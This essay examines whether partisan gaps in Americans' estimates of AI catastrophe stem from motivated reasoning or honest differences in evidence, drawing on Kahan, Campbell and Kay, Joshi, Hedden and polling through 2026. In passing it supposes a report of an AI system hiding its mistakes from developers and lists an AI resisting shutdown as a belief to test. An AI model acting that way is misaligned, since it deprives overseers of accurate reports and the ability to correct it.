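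Oil and coal companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, so Republicans heard the same message from the industry and from their own leaders. On AI, the heads of several leading companies warn of disaster while a Republican president denies the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, sides with the president. Republicans who trust business therefore hear conflicting messages. Democrats' concern about AI has risen steeply, even though no party leader has championed the issue as Al Gore did climate change.

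## Tests that separate value contamination from different evidence

American liberals now worry much more than they did in 2023 that AI will end humanity. Party loyalty and evidence could each explain the change, and the polls would look the same either way.

Statistical controls only sometimes show whether a political gap comes from party loyalty or from something else. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in Gallup's panel of workers used AI frequently. *The Politics of AI* finds that this difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and that it reverses after also controlling for occupation and industry. Education is easy to control for because few people choose their schooling out of loyalty to a party, but party loyalty can shape beliefs, which makes them harder to control for. Even if the political gap in catastrophe estimates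 vanished among people with the same opinion of regulators, party loyalty could still have produced that opinion.

Measuring values directly doesn't separate the two explanations either. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that individualism and egalitarianism were important drivers of attitudes among 3,524 American adults. An egalitarian might dislike AI because they care more about inequality than other people do, or because they expect AI to increase it.

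### How honest people can move apart

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the updated odds, which can be converted back into a probability.

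Suppose Dana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and Eli puts it at 10%. Both read that an AI system hid its mistakes from its developers, and both think this is three times as likely to happen in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

- Dana's odds are 2/98, or 0.020. Multiplied by 3 they become 0.061, a probability of about 6%.
- Eli's odds are 10/90, or 0.111. Multiplied by 3 they become 0.333, a probability of 25%.

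The gap between them has grown from 8 points to 19, although they read the same report and gave it the same weight. Eli's odds were 5.4 times Dana's both before and after the report, so a researcher who compared odds would see no change. With more independent reports of equal weight, the gap would widen further and then narrow. After five reports, Dana would be at 83% and Eli at 96%.

Frank also starts at 10% and reads the same report. But the report helps the other party, whose leaders have been calling for controls on AI, so he finds reasons to dismiss it. He gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 10%. A poll taken now would put Frank close to Dana and far from Eli, although only Frank has made a mistake.

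In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) defines politically motivated reasoning as setting the likelihood ratio, usually without noticing, according to whether accepting the evidence would keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. He distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence because it conflicts with what they already believe. If the report had embarrassed the other party instead, Frank would have given it a likelihood ratio of 3, whereas someone with plain confirmation bias would still have dismissed it.

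Frank's unchanged estimate doesn't by itself show that he is biased, though. Helen is also at 10%, and the report doesn't move her because she read it last month and has already taken it into account, so her correct likelihood ratio is 1. Kahan gives a hypothetical example about climate change in which two of three Republicans already know the study that the experimenter shows them. After everyone has read it, the gap between the parties widens even though nobody is biased.

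Helen's position may be common among people who follow AI. It could explain why, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard lecture raised newcomers' estimates but not those of self-described experts. The experts could just as easily have been stubborn, and without a control group it's hard to tell how much of the newcomers' increase came from the arguments rather than the occasion.

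### How values could get into an estimate

One route to value contamination is identity protection, the motive in Kahan's definition. In an experiment by Kahan and two colleagues, members of the public read a short profile of a highly qualified scientist and rated whether he was an expert on a disputed risk, such as global warming. One profile described a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Half the participants read that the scientist thought the risk was high, and half that he thought it was low. Participants tended to call him an expert when his position matched the usual one in their own cultural group.

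Skill with numbers doesn't seem to protect people from value contamination. In an experiment in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, participants had to work out from a table of results whether something had worked. The larger number in such a table can mislead. If 200 of 250 patients recover with a treatment and 90 of 100 recover without it, more treated patients recover, but at a lower rate (80% against 90%). The most numerate people did substantially better than the rest when the table was about a skin rash. When the same figures were about a gun ban, answers split by politics and became less accurate, and the split was wider among the most numerate.

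Kahan (2013) found something similar with a three-question test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Participants scored an average of 0.65 out of 3, then rated how well the test measured open-mindedness. Some had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. Each side rated the test more highly after reading that its own side did better. This effect was equally strong on the left and the right, and larger among people with higher scores.

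Kahan thinks this behaviour is rational for an individual. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but an opinion that offends friends and colleagues can harm the person who holds it. The same is true of AI, since hardly anybody's private estimate affects what a laboratory does.

The theory of identity protection applies only where a position has become a sign of group membership, and in 2023 fear of extinction by AI was not a sign of belonging to either American party. Kahan also cites experiments on nanotechnology in which people who knew nothing about the subject divided along political lines as soon as they read about it. If people had reacted to AI the same way, a split should have appeared in 2023, when ChatGPT had been in the news for months. So identity protection fits the polls of 2026 better than those of 2023.

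Experts may be less prone to value contamination, at least within their own field. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (Kahan, 2016) describes an experiment with ambiguous legal problems in which changing the politics of the facts swayed members of the public and law students but not judges or lawyers. However, judges learn from many similar cases, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

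A second route is solution aversion, or doubting a problem because one dislikes the remedy. In the best-known experiment from *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014), participants read a scientific statement about how far temperatures would rise and a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When it relied on the free market, such as through new green technology, 55% agreed. The policy made no difference to Democrats. Another of the paper's four studies found a comparable effect on the left, where supporters of gun control became more sceptical about a crime problem.

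Campbell told Duke Today in 2014 that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." Kahan reports a related result for geoengineering, which would cool the planet by technical means. After reading about it, people who favoured free markets found evidence of global warming more convincing, and people hostile to markets found it less convincing.

Solution aversion predicts that people who dislike regulation will think an AI catastrophe unlikely. Neither the 2023 polls nor the views of local officials show this. Republican officials wanted less regulation than Democratic officials but were no more hopeful about AI. Either the effect was weak then, or something else was worrying conservatives and masked the effect.

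The last route, expressive responding, changes only what people say. They give survey answers that show loyalty to their side instead of what they believe. Frank might privately have moved to 25%, as Eli did, but told the pollster 10%.

Researchers test for value contamination by paying people for correct answers. Kahan describes two 2015 studies, by Bullock and colleagues and by Prior, Sood and Khanna, in which such payments made Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual quiz questions more similar. Bullock and colleagues inferred that the gulf between the parties "may be more illusory than real". *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports a later, larger set of four experiments in which 3,364 participants judged whether news was true or false. A small payment for accuracy cut the partisan divide in belief by about 30%, mainly because people became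 more willing to believe true stories that didn't suit their side.

Kahan doubts that paying people for accurate answers reveals what they really believe. Voters don't earn money for having accurate opinions, so the paid answer may be the artificial one. A quiz about known facts also doesn't measure how people weigh new evidence. Bullock and colleagues recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace whose workers are used to guessing what a customer wants.

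Paying people for accuracy may also change partisan answers less when nobody knows the answer. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, gave 1,344 American liberals and conservatives 20 politically sensitive statements, and tested claims that participants were unlikely to have seen before. Payment did little to shift partisan belief in those claims. Stein and colleagues think that people who are unsure form sincere beliefs that suit their side. Questions about AI catastrophe are more like unfamiliar claims than quiz questions, so I expect most partisan answers to them to be sincere too.

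### The case for honest disagreement

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to the two most common experimental designs. In one, researchers describe the same study or expert as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attach the same information to a welcome or an unwelcome source. Both designs change how believable something is, when they are supposed to change only how much a person wants to believe it.

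Kahan's experiment with the scientist's profile shows why value contamination is hard to separate from different evidence. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that global warming is a serious danger and, based on the scientist's qualifications, thinks he is 80% likely to be reliable. She assumes that reliable scientists get such questions right 95% of the time and unreliable ones half the time. If she reads that he considers the danger low, she should lower her confidence in him to 53%. If she reads that he considers it high, she should raise it to 87%. A man who is only 10% sure of the danger, but otherwise shares her assumptions, should do the opposite. Together they reproduce the pattern Kahan found, though neither wants to protect a group.

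Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, similarly argue that the evidence across the whole climate literature fits two explanations equally well: motivated reasoning, and people trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which sources are credible. The second explanation could also account for Campbell and Kay's result. A Republican could honestly trust a scientific claim less when it is paired with a carbon tax, because it may then sound like the work of a campaigner.

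Even the link between reflective thinking and partisan bias looks less secure. *Reasoning about climate change* cites work in which the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for what people already believed about the climate. Reflective people gave their earlier beliefs more weight when they judged something new. This is often sensible, because a stranger who says that most of what you know about a subject is wrong is probably mistaken.

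Explaining everything by priors leaves the priors themselves unexplained. Kahan points out that beliefs about nuclear waste, the death penalty and concealed handguns rest on separate bodies of evidence, yet they cluster by political outlook. Honest reasoning about each issue in isolation shouldn't produce that pattern. It could if each side relies on its own newspapers and experts for every subject, but then we would have to explain why people trust those sources. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) still defends the older view that support for a party motivates people to adopt biased beliefs.

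In the case of AI, I think the sceptics have the stronger argument on method. An experiment that only shows partisans rating the same warning differently would be consistent with both value contamination and different evidence, as are all the polls.

### Five tests and their status for AI

Some designs are better at separating value contamination from different evidence, because the two explanations predict different results. The table lists five. The last column covers published work on catastrophe estimates specifically.

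| Test | If values distort the estimate | If people hold different beliefs | Done for AI catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accurate answers | The party gap shrinks, at least where people were misreporting | The gap stays | Apparently not |
| Give randomly chosen people the same evidence | Partisans who start level move by different amounts | Partisans who start level, and have read the same things, move alike | Yes, but without a published party comparison |
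| Change the party label on a claim | The label has more effect when people see it first | The label has the same effect in any order | Only on neighbouring questions |
| Ask about each step of a risk argument | Gaps appear on every step, and widen once people know the conclusion | Gaps appear on the steps where the parties already disagree | In part |
| Change the remedy and keep the risk the same | Estimates fall when people dislike the remedy | Estimates stay the same | Apparently not |

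#### Payment for accuracy

Bets on extinction are impractical because nobody could collect the winnings, and a forecast for 2100 would pay out too late to interest most people. Researchers could instead pay people for correct answers to related questions with known answers, such as what share of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more (38% in the survey of October 2023). If Republicans guessed low without payment and much higher with it, some of them had been answering out of party loyalty.

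One part of this test, paying for correct answers, has been tried on other facts about AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) paid for correct answers to factual questions in a survey of the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group, 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction techniques, and about 12% could say roughly how many industrial robots their country has per 1,000 workers. Those figures suggest widespread ignorance, which payment can't fix. But everyone was offered payment, including the control group, so the figures don't show whether people would have answered less accurately without it.

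*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a cleverer design, by the economist Michael Thaler, that avoids priors altogether. Each person gives a number that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They are then told that the truth is higher, or that it is lower, and judge whether the message is reliable. Since they considered both directions equally likely, the message's content should not affect how reliable they think it is. People nevertheless put more trust in messages that supported what they wanted to believe. Running this test with the 38% figure would be inexpensive, and a difference between the parties in which messages they trusted would be hard to explain by honest disagreement.

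#### Randomised evidence

Most of the work on AI has used this kind of test. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one argument, and asked again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. Estimates rose by about 1.3 points on average, from a starting average of 24%. For a person starting at exactly 24%, a rise of that size corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07.

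Some results suggest caution about reading bias into small changes in people's estimates. In early rounds, the researchers printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. People rated a fake argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, as the third most compelling. They also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges.

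The argument from expert opinion did worst. It said that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on extinction. The median participant had started at 11%, so lowering their estimate was a reasonable response. A researcher who noticed only that people became less worried after hearing the experts' view might have attributed the drop to hostility toward experts.

AI Impacts doesn't report a comparison by party, and with a sample of 500 we would have learned little from one. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, researchers would need about 930 people from each party to have a good chance of detecting a 1.3-point shift in one party and none in the other. Stronger evidence would help more than a larger sample, because a shift of only 1.3 points leaves little room for the parties to differ.

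*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or praised its benefits. The catastrophic-risk headlines did not draw attention away from problems such as biased software, and participants were much more concerned about immediate harms whichever headlines they saw. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly found, in message tests with 1,063 people, that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising the public in every demographic group. Neither result directly shows whether liberals and conservatives weigh the same warning differently, but Hoes and Gilardi's data would be the obvious place to look if they include participants' politics.

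Experts may already know the arguments that a test presents to them. Field gave machine learning specialists passages by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the passages had no clear effect. These pieces are well known, so many specialists will have met the arguments before.

Battiston and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test of resistance, although it concerned jobs, not catastrophe. In late 2024 they showed a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI to a random subset of 11,418 people. An optimistic statement lowered the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, and a pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. People moved more when the statement contradicted their existing opinion of the technology, so opinion became less polarised.

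The results are roughly what honest updating predicts, whereas motivated reasoners should have resisted the unwelcome statement. If a statement has a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who thinks a claim 10% likely should move up by 15 points, and someone who thinks it 90% likely should move up by only about 6. However, the statements carried no party label, and in 2024 the parties had hardly taken sides on AI.

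#### Altered party labels

Randomly assigning party labels to a claim doesn't by itself separate value contamination from different evidence. A Democrat who learns that Democratic leaders fear AI might adopt the fear out of loyalty, or might reason that people with similar values and better information have looked into it.

The order in which evidence arrives makes no difference to an honest reasoner, because multiplying the prior odds by each likelihood ratio gives the same result in any order. A motivated reasoner who sees a party label first will read everything after it in that light. To test for this, Little and Nunnari took real American ballot proposals and varied which party's supporters seemed to back them, and whether people learned this before or after reading the reasons for and against. An endorsement from a person's own party had more than twice the effect of a good reason.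 But the endorsement had no more effect when it came first, and this held across parties and for both strong and weak partisans.

Their second experiment had no party labels. Participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to support the proposal if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. For those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Arguing seems to bias people more than belonging to a party does. If that carries over to AI, bias is more likely in people who argue about it for a living or as a hobby, including politicians, campaigners and forum posters, than in voters who answer polls.

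Nobody seems to have run the order test on AI risk. Experiments on AI have varied labels in simpler ways, as Toscano and Stone did with candidates' parties. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta varied both the message and the messenger for 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), but the subject was AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation.

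An experiment registered in August 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), may add some evidence on identity. Wang planned to have 600 to 800 people reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or nothing, then divide $100 between organisations and answer questions about AI policy. No results have appeared. The experiment can't show whether identity distorts forecasts, because participants report their expectations about AI only before the reflection. The sample is also small. Wang calculates that the experiment can reliably detect only differences between identity groups of about half a standard deviation or more, and the estimated gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction in September 2026 was 0.43 standard deviations.

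Studies of other subjects suggest what to expect. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, while thinking harder does not. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reached the conclusion in its title using arguments about Barack Obama's health insurance law. Most voters know little about AI, so party cues could have plenty of influence, and the quarrel of September 2026 will have made the context more hostile.

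#### Separate questions for each step

Risk arguments usually have several steps, as in the example of Anna and Ben, who differed only over institutions. One argument in AI Impacts' list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has four steps: people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals, people won't work out how to give those systems goals compatible with human welfare, the systems will be competent enough to gain power, and AIs will then control the future in ways that go against human interests.

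A survey could ask for the probability of each of four steps leading to AI catastrophe, given the ones before it. Suppose an unbiased person would say 70% for each, which gives 24% overall. Someone who would rather not believe the conclusion might say 60% for each and end up at 13%. No single answer looks unreasonable, but together they nearly halve the estimate. A person with an honest objection to one step, who says 38% for that step and 70% for the other three, also ends up at 13%. The step-by-step answers would show whether a low total comes from slightly lower answers throughout or from doubt about one step.

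Patterns in the answers alone could mislead, since a general optimist would also lower their estimate for every step. Researchers could check for this by telling only half of the participants where the steps lead. Those who don't know the conclusion can't adjust their answers to fit it. If the party gap on the early steps appeared only among participants who knew the conclusion, loyalty or wishful thinking would be by far the most likely reason.

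Existing surveys do a little of this. AI Impacts asked its question on the assumption that humanity develops very advanced AI, which removes disagreement about timelines. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, Republicans were more impressed by AI than Democrats but less worried about it, which isn't what one would expect from people who play down every part of the argument. But the questions didn't form a chain, and no survey asked for probabilities that could be multiplied.

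#### A different remedy for the same risk

Campbell and Kay's design would be easy to adapt to AI risk. Everyone would read the same paragraph about the danger of AI, followed by one of two remedies chosen at random, perhaps a federal licensing agency or compulsory private insurance. They would then estimate the chance of catastrophe "if nobody does anything about it". The question needs that condition because a person who thinks a remedy will work would otherwise have a good reason to give a lower estimate after reading about it.

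The closest evidence on AI comes from Engagious, whose message tests in August 2026 found conservatives more receptive to specific interventions than to the idea of "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. After hearing about present problems and future risks, they grudgingly accepted government regulation. So the wording of a remedy affects how much conservatives like it, which is a precondition for solution aversion. But Engagious didn't test whether disliking a remedy made people doubt the danger.

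This would be one of the cheaper tests to run. If the effect on AI were as large as the one on climate change, a rise from 22% to 55%, about 30 Republicans per remedy would be enough to detect it four times out of five. An effect a third of that size would need about 320 per remedy, for a total roughly equal to the number of Republicans in a national poll of 2,000 people.

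## When a political correlation is a reason to doubt an estimate

Researchers have not yet run most of the experiments that could show whether party loyalty distorts estimates of AI catastrophe. Until they do, someone making an estimate may know only that people who share their politics tend to worry more, or less, about AI than people on the other side. Philosophers have asked whether such a correlation should make people less confident in their political opinions in general, and their answers apply to AI with some adjustment.

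### Joshi's argument

*What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, by the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi (2020), starts from nine American disputes, including abortion, gun control, the minimum wage, a carbon tax and illegal immigration. Simon Cullen surveyed 406 people and found that political identification correlated with their answers on each issue at between 0.48 and 0.58.

1. Many of these questions are logically independent. A view on guns doesn't commit anyone to a view on the minimum wage.
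2. People's answers nevertheless fall into two bundles, and many partisans hold a whole bundle with confidence.
3. That confidence is justified only if the partisan's side usually gets the disputed questions right.
4. The two sides give opposite answers, so the other side must usually get them wrong, across unrelated subjects.
5. This needs an explanation, because ignorance and carelessness produce scattered errors and not consistent ones.
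6. If partisans can't find a good explanation, it is more likely that neither side is right about everything, and that something other than the truth holds the bundles together.
7. Partisans should therefore be less confident.

Joshi compares this to a hard physics test. Physicists would mostly agree on the right answers and everyone else would guess, so nobody would expect a second large group to agree on the wrong answers. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* makes a similar point about individuals, that unreliable people are common but people who are reliably wrong are "incredibly rare".

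A partisan who thinks her side is right on at least eight of the nine questions must think the other side is right on at most one. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do that badly about 2% of the time (10 of the 512 possible outcomes), so she needs to explain why her opponents would do worse than chance.

Suppose a Democrat who has never looked into AI is 90% sure the danger is serious, because her party is worried and she thinks it was right about the other nine questions. If she accepts Joshi's argument, her party's view is weak evidence about AI, and she should go back to whatever she would have thought without it. The same applies to a Republican who dismisses the danger because his party does. But a Democrat who has read the technical arguments and finds them convincing can still base her estimate on those arguments.

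Joshi says the pressure to moderate is greater when opinions cluster more tightly. Politics explains 23% to 33% of the variance in answers on his nine disputes, but only about 3% of the variance in concern about extinction by AI, so an American's opinion on AI is still a poor guide to the rest of their politics.

### Why opinions come in bundles

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, by the political scientist Philip Converse (1964), is the classic account of these bundles. Converse measured how closely opinions are linked by how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, and he thought logic contributed little to these links. Logic rules out wanting higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget all at once, yet American adults who wanted more welfare services also tended to be keener on tax cuts.

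Converse thought the main causes were social. A very small number of people combine ideas into packages, and everyone else receives the packages as natural wholes. Most people learn which ideas go together without learning why. Converse expected that a large majority of Americans had learned that Communists are atheists, but that hardly more than a quarter would try to explain the connection.

When Trump listed AI risk as a hoax alongside climate change and the Russia investigation, supporters learned that doubting one goes with doubting the others. The list contains no reason why someone who doubts that the climate is warming should also doubt that AI is dangerous.

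Converse also argued that politicians hold much more consistent packages of political views than voters do. Coppock and Green (2022) describe the same contrast between members of Congress and voters, who loosely mix liberal and conservative ideas. Joshi's argument therefore applies most strongly to politicians, activists and others who have absorbed a whole package, including some of the people who speak most confidently about AI in public.

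### What a partisan can say in reply

A partisan could answer that her side has better sources or better methods. Joshi argues that greater intelligence wouldn't be enough, because less intelligent opponents should make scattered mistakes. Distrust of experts would be a better explanation, since people who reject reliable sources could end up consistently wrong. But Joshi points out that neither party distrusts experts across the board. Conservatives are often closer than liberals to economists' views, and liberals are more likely to think astrology is scientific. On AI, the explanation fails because experts' own estimates run from almost zero to 99%, so either party can find experts who agree with it.

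A good record of predictions would be stronger support. In *Ingroup Deference*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that there is reason to trust effective altruists because they were unusually open to possibilities that sounded like science fiction, and such things have increasingly happened. A record like that helps only on similar questions and only if outsiders can check it, and neither American party has one on AI.

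In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues against step 4. The parties agree on a vast number of questions, such as whether to launch a nuclear strike on Britain, but these aren't political issues because nobody argues about them. Suppose one side is right about 100 questions and the other agrees with it on 95. The second side is wrong on all five disputed questions but right on 95% overall, so there is nothing strange about its members.

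Hedden also offers a model in which holding a common bundle of opinions is a sign of being right. Suppose that many people think for themselves about ten unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each person has a 60% chance of being right on each question. A given person has only about a 0.6% chance (0.6 to the tenth power) of getting all ten right. But every other set of answers is even less likely, so the fully correct set will be the most common, and these people will form a cluster around it. A second cluster might consist of people who copied an opinion leader. Someone at the centre of one of the two clusters who doesn't know which one it is has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, far better than 0.6%.

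In the same model, though, a person's confidence in any answer the two clusters dispute should fall from 60% to about 50%. Hedden adds that evidence about the question itself can justify confidence well above 50%. Hedden and Joshi disagree about whether bundles are suspicious, but both would say a partisan with no other evidence should be less sure of a disputed answer.

### A shared premise

Another reply is that the positions aren't independent, because they follow from one belief about the world. Joshi accepts that this would weaken the argument and exempts libertarians and Marxists, whose views might follow from a core principle. He gives the example of an engineer who plans a moon landing using 2.62 metres per second squared for the moon's gravity, when the true figure is 1.62. That one error explains why all her calculations are wrong.

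A belief about how well markets and regulators correct errors could be a premise of this kind. Someone who thinks markets correct errors quickly and regulators don't has a reason to oppose many business rules, and may also expect AI companies to fix dangerous products before they do great harm. If they are mistaken about markets, they will be wrong about both the rules and AI.

The premise has no bearing on some issues in the bundle, though, such as abortion, and *The Myth of Left and Right* argues that the interests within a party are connected "only socially, not philosophically". The premise also doesn't settle the AI question by itself. Markets usually adjust after failures, as when customers leave an airline after a crash, but nobody would be left to adjust after an accident that killed everyone. A firm believer in markets could therefore give a high estimate if they thought the first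 serious AI failure might kill everyone.

Broader premises have the same weakness. Econlib's *Holcombe, Sowell, and Tim Urban's Ladder* describes the economist Thomas Sowell's attempt to trace political disagreement to "tragic" and "utopian" visions of human beings. Someone with the tragic vision expects grand plans to fail. They might conclude that attempts to control AI will fail, which raises their estimate, or that the experts' alarm is another mistake, which lowers it.

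### Trust in people on one's own side

Few voters can check the arguments about AI themselves, so they have to rely on other people. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people who care only about accuracy could still prefer sources from their own party. A good source needs to be competent and to mean well, and someone who shares your values is less likely to mislead you. On a question such as which health policy is best, that person is also more likely to share your idea of a good result.

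The article also reports an objection to trusting a party because of shared values. One study found that when people's party and their position on an issue stopped matching, 53% of the changes were people changing their position to fit the party, and 28% were people changing party. If people take their values from their party, shared values aren't an independent reason to trust it.

Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, takes the middle view that relying on one's own side is generally sensible, but that people give it too much weight when better sources are available. He cites an experiment in which people read a strong argument for one side of a policy debate and a weak argument for the other. Without party labels, they moved towards the side with the strong argument, but when they learned that their own party in Congress backed the other side, they moved towards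 that side instead.

How much a voter should trust a politician about AI depends on the question. A politician who shares the voter's values is a reasonable guide to whether a pause would be worth the lost jobs or growth, but shared values are almost no evidence that the politician knows when AI will be able to do a scientist's work.

### Which beliefs about AI have a logical link to politics

An estimate of catastrophe combines many separate beliefs, and a person's general political outlook is relevant evidence for only some of them.

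| Belief | Logical route from a political outlook | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators would notice a dangerous system and stop it | Views on the competence of government | Their record with medicines, aircraft and nuclear power |
| Companies would hold back an unsafe product | Views on whether profit or the fear of lawsuits is the stronger incentive | What companies did when they knew of earlier hazards |
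| Rival states would race ahead if one country slowed down | Views on whether rivals keep agreements | Compliance with arms control treaties |
| AI will reach a given ability by a given year | None, except through forecasts of policy | Trends in measured performance |
| A capable AI would resist being switched off | None | Experiments on existing systems |
| Engineers can give an AI safe goals | None | Progress in technical research |

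The exception for timelines is small. A person who expects strict limits on data centres may reasonably expect slower progress, but politics is relevant only to their prediction about the law. Two people who make the same prediction about the law have no political reason to give different dates.

A political belief can be relevant to the risk of AI catastrophe and still support a different estimate from the one its holders give. For example, someone who is sure that China would never slow down has a reason to expect hurried, careless development and so to give a higher estimate. Yet many people who call the danger small use the same belief to argue against a pause. They can consistently hold both views only if they have technical reasons for thinking AI safe, because their belief about China supports a higher estimate.

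By this standard, the party gaps in YouGov's spring 2026 survey are mostly less suspicious, because the widest were over harms where beliefs about institutions matter. The gap over what AI can already do is more suspicious, because how well AI translates text, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of government.

Something that influences one belief shouldn't affect all the others, but it may. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suggests that some people first decide how bad the future looks and then answer every specific question to match. He thinks it would be surprising if people's answers on timelines, the difficulty of controlling AI and the difficulty of governing it were all correlated.

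Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that some of these beliefs should go together. If powerful AI arrives soon and improves quickly, the world has less time to prepare, so people with shorter timelines should give higher estimates of catastrophe. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't explain why the same people also think institutions are incapable of cooperating. Beliefs about AI timelines and beliefs about institutions seem separate enough that a correlation between them is a useful check on an estimate. A person who has lost faith in regulators since an election, and who now also expects powerful AI five years sooner, should ask whether they learned anything about the technology that justifies the new forecast.

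### The origin of a belief

A belief's political origin doesn't show that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, and chemists later confirmed it by other means. *The Genetic Fallacy* uses the case to show that an unreliable origin doesn't make a belief permanently untrustworthy. An estimate of AI catastrophe has no such confirmation, so how a person arrived at it matters more.

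*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses when the origin of a belief should cause worry. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that those from Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he might hold his view because of where he had studied.

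Vavova imagines an experiment in which you read data on whether pets help elderly patients and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to push half the participants towards that conclusion, but they won't say which half. You can't reply that the data really were convincing, because you would think so in either case. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of having been influenced isn't enough, since it applies to every belief.

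The polls allow a rough guess at how likely it is that politics influenced someone's view of AI. In YouGov's September figures, 61 of every 100 liberals and 44 of every 100 conservatives were concerned. If ideology caused the whole gap and pushed nobody the opposite way, then 17 of the 61 concerned liberals (28%) would not have been concerned as conservatives, and 17 of the 56 conservatives who weren't concerned (30%) would have been concerned as liberals.

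Suppose Nora, a concerned liberal, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Owen, an unconcerned conservative, puts it at 4%. If their estimates came from their politics, neither has more reason to trust their own number than the other's, and both might settle on the midpoint, 12%. Nora's estimate should then be 0.72 × 20% + 0.28 × 12%, or about 18%. Owen's should be 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 12%, or about 6%.

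So each moves by about two points, and most of their disagreement remains. The calculation is crude. Worry isn't the same as an estimate, and age and sex explain part of the gap, which makes 28% too high. If politics also made some liberals less worried, that would make 28% too low. There is also no special reason to trust the midpoint, since it would rise if one party's supporters began saying 60%, even without any new evidence.

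Nora and Owen also know things about themselves that a poll doesn't show. If Nora arrived at 20% in 2015, before the parties had noticed the subject, she can put the chance of party influence near zero and keep her estimate. If Owen had no opinion until Trump called the danger a hoax, he should put the chance of party influence close to 100% and move his estimate most of the way to 12%.

Joshi gives another reason for both of them to move a little in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*. Two medieval doctors who disagree about a cure for the plague may both be worse than chance. But each has grounds to think the other is better than chance, so each should moderate their view somewhat. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are in a similar position, because nobody can show that they are good at forecasting it.

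A high estimate is convenient for someone who already wanted to rein in technology companies, and a low one is convenient for someone who already disliked regulation. Both should ask whether they would have accepted the same kind of evidence if it had pointed the other way. Someone impressed by the Anthropic researcher who resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives should ask whether they would have believed one who resigned complaining that it exaggerated the danger. Someone who trusts Jensen Huang's reassurances because he understands the chips has to explain why Dario Amodei's understanding of the models counts for less. Financial interest can't be the reason, because both executives have money at stake.

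An estimate that embarrasses a person's own party is more believable because it is less likely to come from party loyalty. It can still come from loyalty to a smaller group. For example, a Republican who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 40% may have spent years among people who all give that figure.

### A correlation that changed direction

Fixed values are a poor explanation for a correlation that changes direction within a few years. In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals about extinction by AI. By 2026 liberals were far more worried, though the two groups had not swapped views on equality or free markets.

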